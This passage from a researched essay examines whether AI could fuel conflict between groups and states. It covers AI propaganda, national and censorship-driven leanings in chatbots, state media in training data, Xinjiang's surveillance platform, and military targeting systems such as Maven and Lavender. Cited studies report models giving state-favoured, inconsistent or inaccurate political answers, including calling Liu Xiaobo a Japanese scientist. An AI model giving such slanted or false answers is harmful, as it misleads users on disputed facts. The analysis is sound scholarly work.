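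Governments want this capability, and not only authoritarian ones. *U.S. Wants AI Propaganda to "Suppress Dissenting Arguments"* (Biddle, 2025) reported that US Special Operations Command's wish list included software that would use teams of AI agents "to increase the scale of influence operations" abroad. A spokesman replied that the command's AI work requires human oversight and that these operations do not target the American public.

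### Countries already at war

If AI propaganda leads to mass violence, it will probably do so first where people are already fighting. Schroeder and colleagues examine two such countries, Mali and Ethiopia, where the danger takes different forms.

In Mali, the state, Tuareg-led movements, the jihadist group JNIM, and foreign governments and contractors all promote their own accounts of the war online, often as stories of betrayal and liberation. Few institutions can check these accounts. In one survey, about 68 per cent of journalists and media workers worried about censorship or censored themselves, especially on security and justice. Citizens fill the gap by reporting battles and casualties as they happen, using images that no one can verify. A false report of a massacre would look much like a true one and could spread without a sophisticated swarm.

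During Ethiopia's civil war of 2020 to 2022, government officials and their supporters, including many Ethiopians abroad, campaigned on Twitter to portray the Tigray People's Liberation Front as a threat to the country's existence. Dehumanising language about whole groups spread through hashtags. Since then the government has built what researchers call a "media army", with paid activists and influencers who try to drown out other views.

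AI-made images, video and music now promote Ethiopia's ambition to gain access to the Red Sea, and former officials and pro-government accounts have spread some of this material. Ethiopia has had no coast since Eritrea became independent in 1993, so any access would have to come through a neighbour. Propaganda that presents access to the sea as national destiny could make Ethiopians less willing to accept a compromise.

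Neither case shows that online material caused killing. Hostile posts rise during wars partly because people are being killed, and the case studies cannot separate this from any effect the posts have on the killing. They do show that the hatred, the organisers and the audience already exist, so AI would not have to create them. Posen's argument that a little rabble-rousing has a large effect where groups already fear each other would apply to both countries.

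AI-made propaganda is somewhat less dangerous in languages that models handle poorly. Current models are noticeably worse in most African languages than in English, and a fake account posing as a neighbour is easy to catch if it gets the idiom wrong. But the systems that platforms use to find hate speech are also worse in these languages, and attackers can hire local speakers to correct the text.

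Internet access is another limit. Only about 36 per cent of people in the International Telecommunication Union's Africa region were online in 2025, and radio remained the most widely used source of news across 38 African countries in a recent survey. But the people who are online include journalists, preachers, teachers and politicians whom others listen to. A fake that reaches a talk-show host can reach villages with no internet access, and by then it has lost any clues that might have shown it was fake. The spillovers between villages that Yanagizawa-Drott found suggest that propaganda can draw people into violence even if they never heard it themselves.

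## Could AI divide the world along cultural lines?

AI could divide people even without a deliberate propaganda campaign, if each society comes to rely on systems that describe the world as its own government or culture sees it. How much that would matter depends on the older question of whether cultural differences cause war.

### Does cultural difference cause war?

The best-known argument that the world divides along cultural lines appeared soon after the Cold War. In *The Clash of Civilizations?*, the political scientist Samuel Huntington (1993) predicted that the main conflicts of the future would be between states and groups from different civilizations. He defined a civilization as the broadest cultural group that people identify with, short of humanity as a whole. He counted seven or eight, including the Western, Islamic, Confucian and Hindu.

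Several of his claims bear on AI. He thought that more contact between peoples makes them more conscious of their differences, and that cultural differences are harder to compromise on than political ones, because a communist can become a democrat but a Russian cannot become an Estonian. He also thought that the West provokes a reaction elsewhere when it promotes democracy and liberalism as universal values.

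Many wars fit this picture and many don't, so examples settle very little. In *Identity and Conflict*, Gartzke and Gleditsch (2006) found that, in their data on the period after the Second World War, states from different civilizations were less likely to have a militarised dispute (a threat or use of force between states, with or without deaths) than states from the same civilization. In a given year, a pair from different civilizations had a 0.40 per cent chance of a dispute, compared with 1.21 per cent for a pair from the same civilization. Although 63 per cent of disputes crossed a civilizational boundary, this doesn't support Huntington, because 84 per cent of all the pairs of states that could have had a dispute also crossed one.

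Part of that gap probably exists because neighbours tend to share a culture and also have more to quarrel about. But after allowing for other causes of disputes, Gartzke and Gleditsch found little sign that states with different dominant cultures clash more, and if anything they clash less.

Two earlier tests also produced evidence against the thesis. Russett, Oneal and Cox (2000), in *Clash of Civilizations, or Realism and Liberalism Déjà Vu?*, studied disputes from 1950 to 1992. Shared borders, alliances, relative power, democracy and trade explained these disputes much better than civilization did, and disputes across civilizational lines became less common as the Cold War waned. Huntington (2000), in *Try Again*, replied that the Cold War made up well over 90 per cent of the period studied, and that his thesis was about the years after it.

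Huntington had a point, and the other test only partly addresses it. In *Clear and Present Strangers*, Henderson and Tucker (2001) found that from 1816 to 1945, states of the same civilization were more likely to fight each other than states of different ones. From 1989 to 1992, civilization made no significant difference. But there were very few wars between states in those four years, so the study might have found no significant difference even if Huntington was right.

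These studies cover conflict between states, but much intercultural violence happens within states. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War*, Fearon and Laitin (2003) found that more ethnically or religiously diverse countries were no more likely to have a civil war once they controlled for income and growth.

In 1996 the same two political scientists argued that most neighbouring ethnic groups live in peace, and described two ways they can do so. In the first, people are careful because they expect a quarrel between two individuals to spiral into a fight between their groups. In the second, each group ignores offences by the other's members because it trusts the other group to find and punish its own culprits. This works only if both groups roughly agree about who did what. A false rumour could ruin it, and so could two AI systems that give the groups different accounts of the same crime.

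Cultural difference alone is a poor predictor of war, so an AI system that made two societies more different would not obviously make them more likely to fight. A system that made them fear each other, or weakened the arrangements that keep their disputes from escalating, would be much more worrying.

### Threats to safety and threats to values

A group can feel that another group threatens its safety and property, or its values and way of life. Researchers have long disagreed about which kind of threat causes more conflict. The question is hard to settle because the two usually occur together, and it would be unethical to threaten a real community as an experiment.

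In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) simulated a town in which a large language model played 25 residents, each with a distinct persona. They split the residents into two arbitrary groups and repeatedly inserted beliefs into their perception and memory, for example that a resident strongly felt physically threatened by the other group, or felt that the other group threatened the resident's traditions. Some runs had one kind of threat, some had both, and some had neither.

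Over three simulated days, threats to safety raised the rate of hostile acts about twice as much as threats to values (coefficients of 0.33 and 0.16). When both were present, the threat to values added almost nothing. Threats to values made agents favour their own group, and nearly all of these threats' effect on hostility came through that bias. Peaceful contact between the groups arose without prompting from the researchers, and less hostility followed it.

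This is direct evidence about a language model but only indirect evidence about people. The model learned from human writing, which includes many theories about why groups fight, so its agents may just be acting out what people have written. The groups also had no religion, history or past killings to avenge, which probably makes threats to values look weaker than they are. Abdurahman and colleagues respond that arbitrary groups should weaken both kinds of threat. They suggest using such simulations to find possible mechanisms, which researchers can then check against real-world data.

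One result already fits poorly with such data. Hateful language in the simulated town did not lead to more hostile acts later, whereas hate radio in Rwanda did draw people into the killing. Conversations between agents in a café may be a poor model of broadcasts from a radio station backed by militias. The finding that fear for safety matters most is more believable because it agrees with Posen's account of how wars between ethnic groups start.

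### National leanings in AI models

There is good evidence that models from different countries describe political subjects differently. For *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in whichever of the six official UN languages each model supported. In a new conversation, the same model then rated how positive each description was. The researchers never asked for an opinion, so the test resembled ordinary use fairly closely.

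American models prompted in English gave more favourable descriptions of Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models prompted in Chinese gave more favourable descriptions of Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. Averaged across all the models, descriptions were relatively favourable to pro-Russian and pro-Soviet figures when the prompt was in Russian.

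Other studies found similar leanings on history and territory. *Geopolitical biases in LLMs* (2025) gave models a neutral description of a historical event, followed by an American and a Chinese view of it. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini chose the American view 81 per cent of the time, and 83 per cent when told to avoid bias, which was no real difference. When the researchers changed the countries' names, the figure fell to 26 per cent, so the model was responding to the names as well as to the arguments.

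*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 17 models on the sovereignty of Taiwan, which China claims. Fifteen took inconsistent stances in Chinese and English, and all the Chinese models failed the benchmark. Failing partly means disagreeing with the benchmark's makers, since any such test has to assume a right answer to a disputed question. The finding that models are inconsistent between languages depends less on that assumption.

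In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) investigated where these leanings come from. Developers first train a model to predict vast amounts of text (pre-training) and then shape how it answers people (post-training). Bladon and Bent compared seven small models before and after post-training. The models read about invented incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which country had acted more justifiably.

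Before post-training, six of the seven models were close to neutral about China. Afterwards, all three Western models were less favourable to China, and three of the four Chinese models were more favourable. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 changed the most, from roughly even odds to about 18 to 1 in China's favour.

However, Qwen accounts for much of the result. The other three Chinese models ended up near neutral or somewhat against China. Six of the seven models moved in the expected direction, but this could be chance (p = 0.125). A test that accounted for the size of the shifts was only just significant (p = 0.032).

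A model's country of origin seems to matter very little to its answers on ordinary domestic politics. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) put 67 questions from a Swiss voter guide to 66 models from five countries and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament. The models were close together, to the left of the parliament's centre, and country of origin had no detectable effect. Leading models agreed with each other more than politicians in the same Swiss party did.

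Barmettler's result is consistent with the others, because a Chinese and an American model can agree about a Swiss minimum wage and disagree about Taiwan. The models' national leanings appear mainly on leaders, borders and past wrongs, where a government has a stake. These are also the subjects groups tend to use to judge whether their neighbours are dangerous.

### How a government's views get into a model

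AI could divide the world along cultural lines most directly through laws that control what it says. Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that harms the nation's image. Companies must register a service before offering it to the public. According to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, companies had registered 611 services and 306 apps by November 2025.

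For *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating each question 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused to answer between 10 and 60 per cent of the time, and the five American models less than 3 per cent. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 per cent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the Nobel Peace Prize laureate whom China imprisoned, as a Japanese scientist.

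The gap in refusals was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so weaker technology is unlikely to explain it. Pan and Xu caution that their comparison cannot prove that regulation caused the gap.

Governments can also influence models they do not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of web text that developers use to train models. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. They made up only 1.64 per cent of the Chinese text, but outnumbered documents from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. The share was as high as 24 per cent among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere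 on the web.

The researchers further trained Meta's Llama 2 on scripted news to see whether such text changes a model. After only 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. Other state-controlled news and general Chinese web text had weaker effects, which suggests that the scripting itself matters.

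Commercial models show the expected pattern. Nine research assistants compared GPT-3.5's answers about China in Chinese and English, without knowing which was which, and judged the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75 per cent of the time. On questions unrelated to China, they split evenly. Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of their language's speakers. Where the press was less free, models were more favourable to the government in the local language than in English. This last result is only a correlation, but it fits the experiments well.

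Bladon and Bent trace models' national leanings to post-training, while Waight and colleagues trace them to the text that models learn from. Both probably contribute. Bladon and Bent accept that a model could pick up a leaning in pre-training that their multiple-choice test does not reveal. The distinction matters because a company can change its post-training fairly easily but cannot remove state media from the web. A government that notices its media influencing models also has a reason to publish more.

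Because a chatbot's answers can depend on the language of the question, neighbours could get different accounts of a dispute from the same chatbot. This could be most dangerous where a minority speaks the language of a neighbouring state. Gartzke and Gleditsch found that two states are particularly prone to conflict when a group that dominates one is a minority in the other. If Buyl and colleagues' results hold for newer models, a Russian speaker in Estonia may get an account of events closer to Moscow's than an Estonian speaker does, even if both use an American product.

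Developers can probably reduce this problem. Barmettler also asked leading models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums in the country's four national languages. Mistral's model was consistent across languages only 50 per cent of the time, compared with 98 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4.

### Do people discount a rival's AI?

National leanings would matter less if people were sceptical of foreign models. *The persuasive power of large language models* (Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst, 2026) tested this on 403 American adults. About half read that they would talk to DiscoveryAI, from an American company, and the rest to ZhengheAI, from a Chinese one. Both names were invented, and everyone talked to GPT-4o. It argued over three rounds against the participant's view on either whether national security requires some government surveillance or whether social media makes people stupid.

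Participants moved about 10 points towards the AI's position on a scale of 0 to 100, and the label made no detectable difference. They initially trusted the Chinese model's honesty and goodwill less, but thought it just as competent. Only 10 of the participants' 1,209 messages disparaged the AI or its origin, and these were about equally common under both labels.

The study was large enough to rule out a moderate difference between the labels, but not a small one. Its larger weakness is that neither topic involved a conflict between China and the United States. An American who accepts a Chinese chatbot's argument about social media might still reject its argument about Taiwan. Participants had also never heard of ZhengheAI, so they knew of no scandals or past lies that might make them distrust it. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that labeling a chatbot's origin would protect the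 public from foreign influence operations.

### Separate AIs or the same few everywhere

People have two nearly opposite fears about where this leads. The first is that each society will have its own AI and societies will no longer share the same facts. This separation has already started, since China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023. If every chatbot in a country tells people that a disputed island has always belonged to them, the country's leaders will struggle to win public support for a compromise, much as they would after a propaganda campaign.

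Societies have long had separate newspapers, schoolbooks and censors, so national chatbots deepen divisions mainly if they replace sources that used to cross borders. Shared culture doesn't guarantee peace. Serbs and Croats fought each other despite having much of their language in common, while the United States and the Soviet Union shared very little media and never fought each other directly.

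The other fear is that a few foreign models will wear away local cultures and provoke a backlash. The close agreement between models in Barmettler's study gives some reason for this concern. So does Buyl and colleagues' finding that Jais and Silma, two models built for Arabic speakers, are far from most Western models on a scale from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. If people in the Gulf mostly used American models, they would get a rather different view of minorities, equality and human rights than these local models give.

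Nobody has measured whether using a foreign model changes a culture. Participants in Liu and colleagues' experiment showed almost no resentment, although Huntington's claim that Western values provoke a reaction might suggest they would. But they were paid volunteers who talked for a few minutes about subjects that few people hold sacred. A religious community might react very differently if the chatbot that helps its children with homework kept contradicting its teachings. Politicians could also use a few offensive answers to stir up anger among people who had never seen those answers.

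It is hard to prevent both the loss of local cultures and division between societies, because separate national AI systems protect local cultures but give societies less in common, and shared global systems do the reverse.

### Why states want their own AI, and whether it helps

Both fears give governments a reason to want models from their own country or region. Several already exist, including GigaChat, built by Russia's Sberbank, and Jais, built by G42 in the United Arab Emirates. The German-based OpenGPT-X project designed Teuken to reflect European values better than models centred on English. Some governments want a model that works well in their language and respects local customs, and some want to control what their citizens hear, though the same project can serve both aims.

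Another reason to build a domestic model is to avoid depending on a rival. A country that runs its schools, courts and ministries on a rival's AI has to trust that rival not to cut off access or quietly change the answers in a future dispute. The rival cannot credibly promise this, so the country faces a version of Fearon's commitment problem. Liu and colleagues' result strengthens the case for a domestic model, because citizens may not discount a foreign model's answers when they should. But a domestic model can also carry propaganda. Where the state controls most of what people publish in the local language, a model trained mainly on that text will tend to repeat the state's views.

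Having many AI systems could also help protect peace. Buyl and colleagues doubt that any model can be ideologically neutral and worry that efforts to make models "unbiased" could become a political tool. They draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who argues that democracies should let opposing views compete openly rather than suppress their differences. If several models are widely used, no single company or government can change what every society hears. People can compare their accounts of a border clash, and a mistake by one model is less likely to mislead both sides. Countries with their own models may also resent foreign ones less.

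This argument depends on people being able to use more than one system. Having many national models offers little protection if each country permits only its own, because that is the separation people fear. An Indian and a Pakistani who could each question both countries' models about Kashmir would be better off than if each had only one approved source, although they might not bother to ask both. Governments that control the news also have the strongest reasons to restrict which chatbots people can use, so access to several models is least likely in the countries where it would help most.

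## Does AI surveillance prevent conflict or provoke it?

Governments that control what people read usually also want to know what they say, where they go and whom they meet. AI makes this surveillance much cheaper, because software can monitor more camera footage and messages than any police force has the staff to review. Some governments say that such surveillance keeps the peace between groups, while critics expect it to lead to a worse conflict later. There is fairly good evidence that surveillance reduces protest in the short run, but almost none on whether it prevents civil war.

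### From a face to an arrest

AI surveillance has four steps: collecting data, linking the data to a person, judging how suspicious that person is, and acting on the judgement. The best-documented system is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which police use in Xinjiang, a region of north-west China with about 13 million Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims. For Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, security specialists reverse-engineered the phone app that connects police to the platform.

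The platform collects data from street cameras, checkpoints and sensors that pick up the identifying codes of nearby phones. It also draws on records of electricity use, petrol purchases and parcel deliveries. Officials add details such as height, blood type and religious status, often during compulsory home visits.

It then links all this to the person's national identity number. Facial recognition software turns a face in a camera image into a list of numbers and looks for a stored face with a very similar list. Car number plates and phones can be traced to their owners in much the same way, so a single file can hold a person's journeys, contacts and habits.

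Next, the platform flags behavior it treats as abnormal, such as using too much electricity, using a phone registered to someone else or leaving one's home area without permission. The app also lists 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp, as suspicious. Finally, the platform sends an "investigative mission" to an officer, who questions the person flagged and records whether they need further investigation.

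Much of this surveillance seems to run on simple rules. For example, if a car's driver is not its registered owner, an officer has to investigate. The central system may be more sophisticated, but Human Rights Watch could not examine it. The Global Issues interview *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) describes the system as giving individuals risk scores that lead to pre-emptive detention.

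Even a far more accurate system would flag mostly innocent people, because very few people plan violence. Suppose 1,300 of 13 million people are planning an attack, and a system flags 99 per cent of them and 1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag about 1,290 plotters and 130,000 innocent people, so about 99 in every 100 flags would be wrong. A careful police force could treat a flag as a reason to investigate further, but in Xinjiang a flag often led to detention.

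### One week in Xinjiang

The Autonomous Regional Party Committee's leaked *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin* (2017) reports that the platform flagged 24,412 people as suspicious in four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017. Officials criminally detained 706 of them and sent 15,683, about 22 times as many, to "education and training", the official name for the camps.

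Some of the people flagged had moved away, did not match their identity documents or were dead. The bulletin called people who were hard to check "risks within risks" and ordered local officials to track them down, rather than treating these cases as a sign that the data were unreliable. According to ICIJ, the network of journalists that published the document, a specialist in authenticating classified Chinese papers found that the leaked files fully matched official templates.

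Human Rights Watch cites credible estimates that the camps held up to a million people. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that China's treatment of Uyghurs and other mainly Muslim groups may amount to crimes against humanity (ISHR, *breaking down the UN's Xinjiang report*). Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that hundreds of thousands of Uyghurs were still in prison.

China's government says these policies stopped terrorism. Xinjiang had seen serious violence, including riots in 2009 and a market bombing in 2014. Khaosod English's *No Terror Incidents in Xinjiang for Three Years, China Says* (2019) reported the official claim of no attacks for nearly three years. Xinhua's *Xinjiang builds stronger foundations for stability, peace and security* (2025) summarises a more recent white paper that makes a similar case. According to DW, a spokesman for the exiled World Uyghur Congress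 replied to an earlier official report that counter-terrorism was an excuse for suppressing Uyghurs.

Outsiders can't check the claim, because the government tightly controls information about violence in the region. Even if it is true, AI may be only a small part of the reason, because the surveillance arrived alongside mass detention, a dense network of street-corner police stations and some 200,000 officials sent to visit people's homes. Most of the behaviour the app treats as suspicious also has no clear connection to terrorism.

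Counting only attacks by Uyghurs also leaves out most of the harm. When a state locks up a large part of one ethnic group, that is already an intercultural conflict, in which the state uses nearly all of the force.

### What language models add

For years, computers were much better at recognising a Uyghur's face than at interpreting what that person said, so someone who knew the language had to listen to calls and read messages. A language model can now translate and summarise huge numbers of messages and speech transcripts, and pick out those that sound angry or mention a protest.

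*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) describes how China is trying to do this. Companies have little reason to build good models for 12 million Uyghurs or 6 million Tibetans in a country of 1.4 billion, and DeepSeek and other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan poorly. The state therefore pays for the work. A national laboratory set up in Beijing in 2023 is developing models in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean. It wants to build a platform that analyses text, sound, images and video, tracks public opinion and gives early warning of trouble.

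Police and courts are also starting to use language models. In 2025, many Chinese police forces announced that they had adopted DeepSeek for tasks such as predicting risks and dispatching officers. If prosecutors in Shanghai want to go against a model's recommendation and drop a case, they have to explain why and fill in an approval form, which makes leniency more work than following the recommendation.

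Ryan and colleagues rely heavily on procurement notices, company material and state media. They warn that officials and vendors have reasons to exaggerate, so some of these systems may work badly or hardly exist. The Human Rights Foundation, a campaigning group, paid for the research, although much of the evidence comes from the Chinese state's own documents. Systems that work badly could still harm people, for example if a model misreads a joke in Uyghur and police are sent to someone's door.

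### Facial recognition and protest in China

The best evidence on whether AI surveillance reduces unrest comes from *AI-tocracy*, by Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023). They used news reports to count 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China from 2014 to 2020. They also searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 that police and other security agencies had signed with facial recognition companies.

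When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it usually varies), police purchases of AI surveillance technology rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Directly comparing unrest in places with more and less of the technology is therefore misleading, because places prone to unrest also tend to have more AI surveillance.

The researchers avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but does not depend on what the police have bought. They identified which local weather conditions usually accompanied unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. They then checked whether the same conditions led to less unrest in prefectures where the police already had more AI.

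A one-standard-deviation increase in police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter, and AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by about half. Cameras alone had no effect. Facial recognition bought by public hospitals, schools and other civilian bodies made no clear difference either, so the result is probably due to policing rather than to local government being more modern in general.

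The finding is credible but not very precise. The main estimate is significant only at the 10 per cent level, though adding some controls makes it firmer. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's stability. We can also learn little about Xinjiang from their main analysis, because it leaves out provincial contracts, which are almost 40 per cent of the region's police AI contracts.

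The main difficulty in applying the study to war is that it counted protests, such as public demands for aid or a change of policy. These are very different from armed revolt, and may even be how people settle a dispute without it. Fewer protests could mean that a conflict is fading, or that people have lost a peaceful way to pursue it.

### Surveillance beyond China

Police contracts also helped Chinese companies sell abroad. After winning a first contract in a place with recent unrest, companies became about three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, found 1,636 international deals for surveillance AI from 2008 to 2021. China was the exporter in 250 of them and the United States in 215. China's sales were skewed towards autocracies and weak democracies, but American sales and China's exports of other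 advanced technologies were not.

Autocracies and weak democracies also bought more surveillance AI from China in years of unrest, while mature democracies did not. These purchases coincided with less fair elections and other signs of democratic decline. This doesn't show that the technology caused the decline, because a government that is already becoming more repressive may also buy more cameras. Beraja and colleagues point to press reports of political uses in Myanmar, Uganda and Zambia. In 2019 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Huawei technicians had helped the Ugandan and Zambian governments spy on opponents. Huawei denied this.

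Democracies use these tools too, and Israel uses them on Palestinians, with whom it is in conflict. Amnesty International's *Automated Apartheid* (2023) describes a system called Red Wolf at checkpoints in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. It scans Palestinians' faces, compares them with a database that has records only of Palestinians, and helps soldiers decide who may pass. Israel's army says its surveillance is necessary for security. Former Israeli soldiers have criticised such systems in public, which would be extremely dangerous for an officer in Xinjiang, but the Palestinians of Hebron can't vote out the government that runs the checkpoints.

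Israel also watched Gaza closely. On 7 October 2023, Hamas and its allies used drones to disable cameras along the border fence, broke through and killed about 1,200 people. Israeli intelligence had obtained a version of the plan more than a year earlier, but officials thought Hamas could not carry it out. In the war that followed, the Israeli army used surveillance data to help choose targets.

### Does repression end dissent or postpone it?

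Political scientists have studied repression for decades without agreeing on its effects. Christian Davenport's review *State Repression and Political Order* (2007) found that governments almost always respond to dissent with repression, but that repression sometimes reduces later dissent, sometimes increases it and sometimes does neither.

Surveillance might prevent civil wars by helping weak states find rebels. Fearon and Laitin thought that such wars start mainly where poor and badly policed states can't find small bands of rebels. Surveillance could also let the police punish individuals instead of whole villages, which should make fewer enemies.

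Even indiscriminate force sometimes reduces insurgent attacks for a while. In *Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (2009), Jason Lyall compared Chechen villages shelled by Russian artillery with similar villages that were not shelled. Insurgent attacks fell by 24 per cent in the shelled villages relative to the others.

Critics reply that surveillance aimed at one group gives its members more reason to rebel. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min (2010), in *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, found that groups shut out of state power are more likely to take up arms, especially if they lost that power recently. When checkpoints stop only one group, its members are reminded every day that the state excludes them.

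Surveillance may also make a government less willing to compromise. In *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), Xu Xu found that Chinese counties with new digital surveillance arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a government has to keep most people fairly content when it can't tell who opposes it. Once it can identify its opponents, it can arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

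If Xu is right, surveillance creates a version of Fearon's commitment problem. A minority may keep its language rights or self-government partly because the government fears unrest. If the government expects surveillance to let it control unrest soon, it can't credibly promise to respect those rights afterwards. The minority then has a reason to revolt before the surveillance system is finished, so the most dangerous period could be while the state is still building it.

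Repression can also remove the people who might negotiate. In 2014 China sentenced Ilham Tohti, a Uyghur economist who had called for dialogue between Uyghurs and the Han Chinese majority, to life in prison. If the state weakened, Uyghurs and Han would have fresh memories of the camps and few leaders whom both sides trusted. Posen's account of Yugoslavia suggests that this could lead to war.

But a surveillance state can also fall peacefully. East Germany had around 90,000 full-time secret police, and its government still collapsed in the autumn of 1989 with almost no bloodshed. Syria also had extensive secret police, but its 2011 protests turned into a civil war that killed hundreds of thousands of people. Syria's sectarian divisions and its army's willingness to shoot protesters probably mattered more than how much the police knew.

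AI surveillance therefore probably makes revolt less likely while the state stays strong, but it probably also makes violence between groups worse if the state later breaks down. Nobody has tested the second claim, because the technology has been widely used for only about a decade. A state that never broke down would avoid that violence, but the minority might live under permanent oppression.

### Across borders

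Surveillance of a minority often extends to its members abroad. According to Human Rights Watch, Chinese authorities have pressed Turkic Muslims in other countries for their addresses, phone numbers and workplaces. Officers also receive instructions through the Xinjiang app to investigate people with foreign links and to question the relatives of anyone who stays abroad too long, so an exile who phones home may prompt the police to visit a parent.

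Language models could extend this much further. The Beijing laboratory plans to analyse posts from countries along the Belt and Road, China's network of overseas infrastructure projects, in the same way as posts from China's minority regions. More than a million Uyghur speakers live in Central Asia and Turkey, and there are Tibetan communities in India and Nepal. Ryan and colleagues document this as a research aim but don't show a working system abroad.

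Pursuing exiles can badly damage relations between states. In 2023 Canada accused Indian agents of involvement in the killing of a Sikh separatist near Vancouver. India denied it, and the two countries later expelled each other's diplomats. AI had no known part in the killing, and neither country came close to war. Weaker states may not protest much. Ethnic Kazakhs were among the people detained in Xinjiang, but Kazakhstan's government avoided a confrontation with China.

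Governments also spy on each other, and AI could help keep the peace by showing each side how strong the other is. A rival's intentions are harder to learn. Germany dismissed Russia's warning in July 1914, and Israel dismissed Hamas's attack plan. More intercepted messages would not have helped much if officials had already decided what to believe.

A longer-term fear is that a government with complete control at home could go to war without worrying about its own people. In the earlier example of Fearon's model, war cost each side 10, and both preferred a settlement that gave A between 50 and 70 to fighting. If A's leaders can silence everyone who suffers from the war, they may feel a cost of only 2. They will then demand at least 58, and the range shrinks from 20 points to 12. A peaceful bargain still exists, but a smaller mistake about who would win is enough to rule it out.

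Evidence from Russia gives this fear some support. Reuters reported in 2023 that police in Moscow had used facial recognition on the metro to detain known protesters before they could join new demonstrations. Russia also jailed critics of the war in Ukraine and closed independent media, so it is unclear how much the cameras helped suppress protest.

Powerful insiders may usually do more than crowds to restrain an autocrat, though. In *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012), Jessica Weeks found that autocracies in which powerful civilian insiders can hold the leader to account start conflicts no more often than democracies do, while regimes run by a single strongman or by the military start more. Surveillance would then be most dangerous for other countries if a ruler used it to watch ministers and generals. The Xinjiang app already tracks junior officials, recording officers' locations and scoring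 officials on how well they carry out their tasks.

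## Does military AI make war likelier or harder to stop?

Armed forces have used software that recognizes objects such as missile launchers in satellite images to find and strike targets much faster in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. None of those wars began because of AI, and nobody has shown that military AI has made any war more likely. The case that it could do so rests on arguments about how much the side that starts a war stands to lose, how long leaders have to think, how well rivals can judge each other's strength, and whether nuclear weapons can stay hidden.

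### What military AI does now

Drones and satellites record far more than people can watch. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Armies therefore use image-recognition software to screen the images first. As of September 2024, Ukraine's Avengers system was scanning drone footage and flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week, according to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026).

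AI also guides weapons. A soldier usually steers a small attack drone by radio, so the enemy can jam the signal and make the drone miss. Russia's Lancet drones carry a computer that can recognise a target at the end of the flight, when jamming is often worst. This is a step towards autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further action by a person. Kempkey and colleagues found that neither side in Ukraine had yet fielded fully autonomous swarms of drones, though the components were maturing quickly.

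In Gaza, Israel's army reportedly used AI to suggest both people and buildings to attack. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants early in the war. Some said they spent about 20 seconds on each name, although they knew the system was wrong about 10 per cent of the time. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts checked targets independently.

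The United States used AI on the largest scale in its war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. Its main AI tool was the Maven Smart System, which the software company Palantir built for the Pentagon. Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Image-recognition software draws a box around each possible target. An officer uses the same program to pick a target, compare the aircraft and weapons that could reach it (by time, distance and fuel), order the strike and watch the result.

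Anthropic's language model Claude helped users query the data and rank targets. After a strike, the combined system could read the damage reports and produce a new target list within minutes, according to Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026).

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, which CSIS describes as ten times what was possible before Maven. The White House put the total after 38 days at more than 13,000. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 soldiers using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 staff in the 2003 Iraq war. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) points out that it is still unclear how much of the work in Iran the software did.

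### Fewer soldiers at risk

A government that can send machines instead of soldiers has less reason to avoid a war. In *How AI is changing the nature of war and conflict*, Dodwell (2026) reports the latest Global Peace Index's prediction that AI will make the world less peaceful, partly by "lowering the marginal cost of lethality". The index records 61 active conflicts involving a state, the most since the Second World War. But most of those conflicts have obvious causes unrelated to AI, so the count is poor evidence for the prediction.

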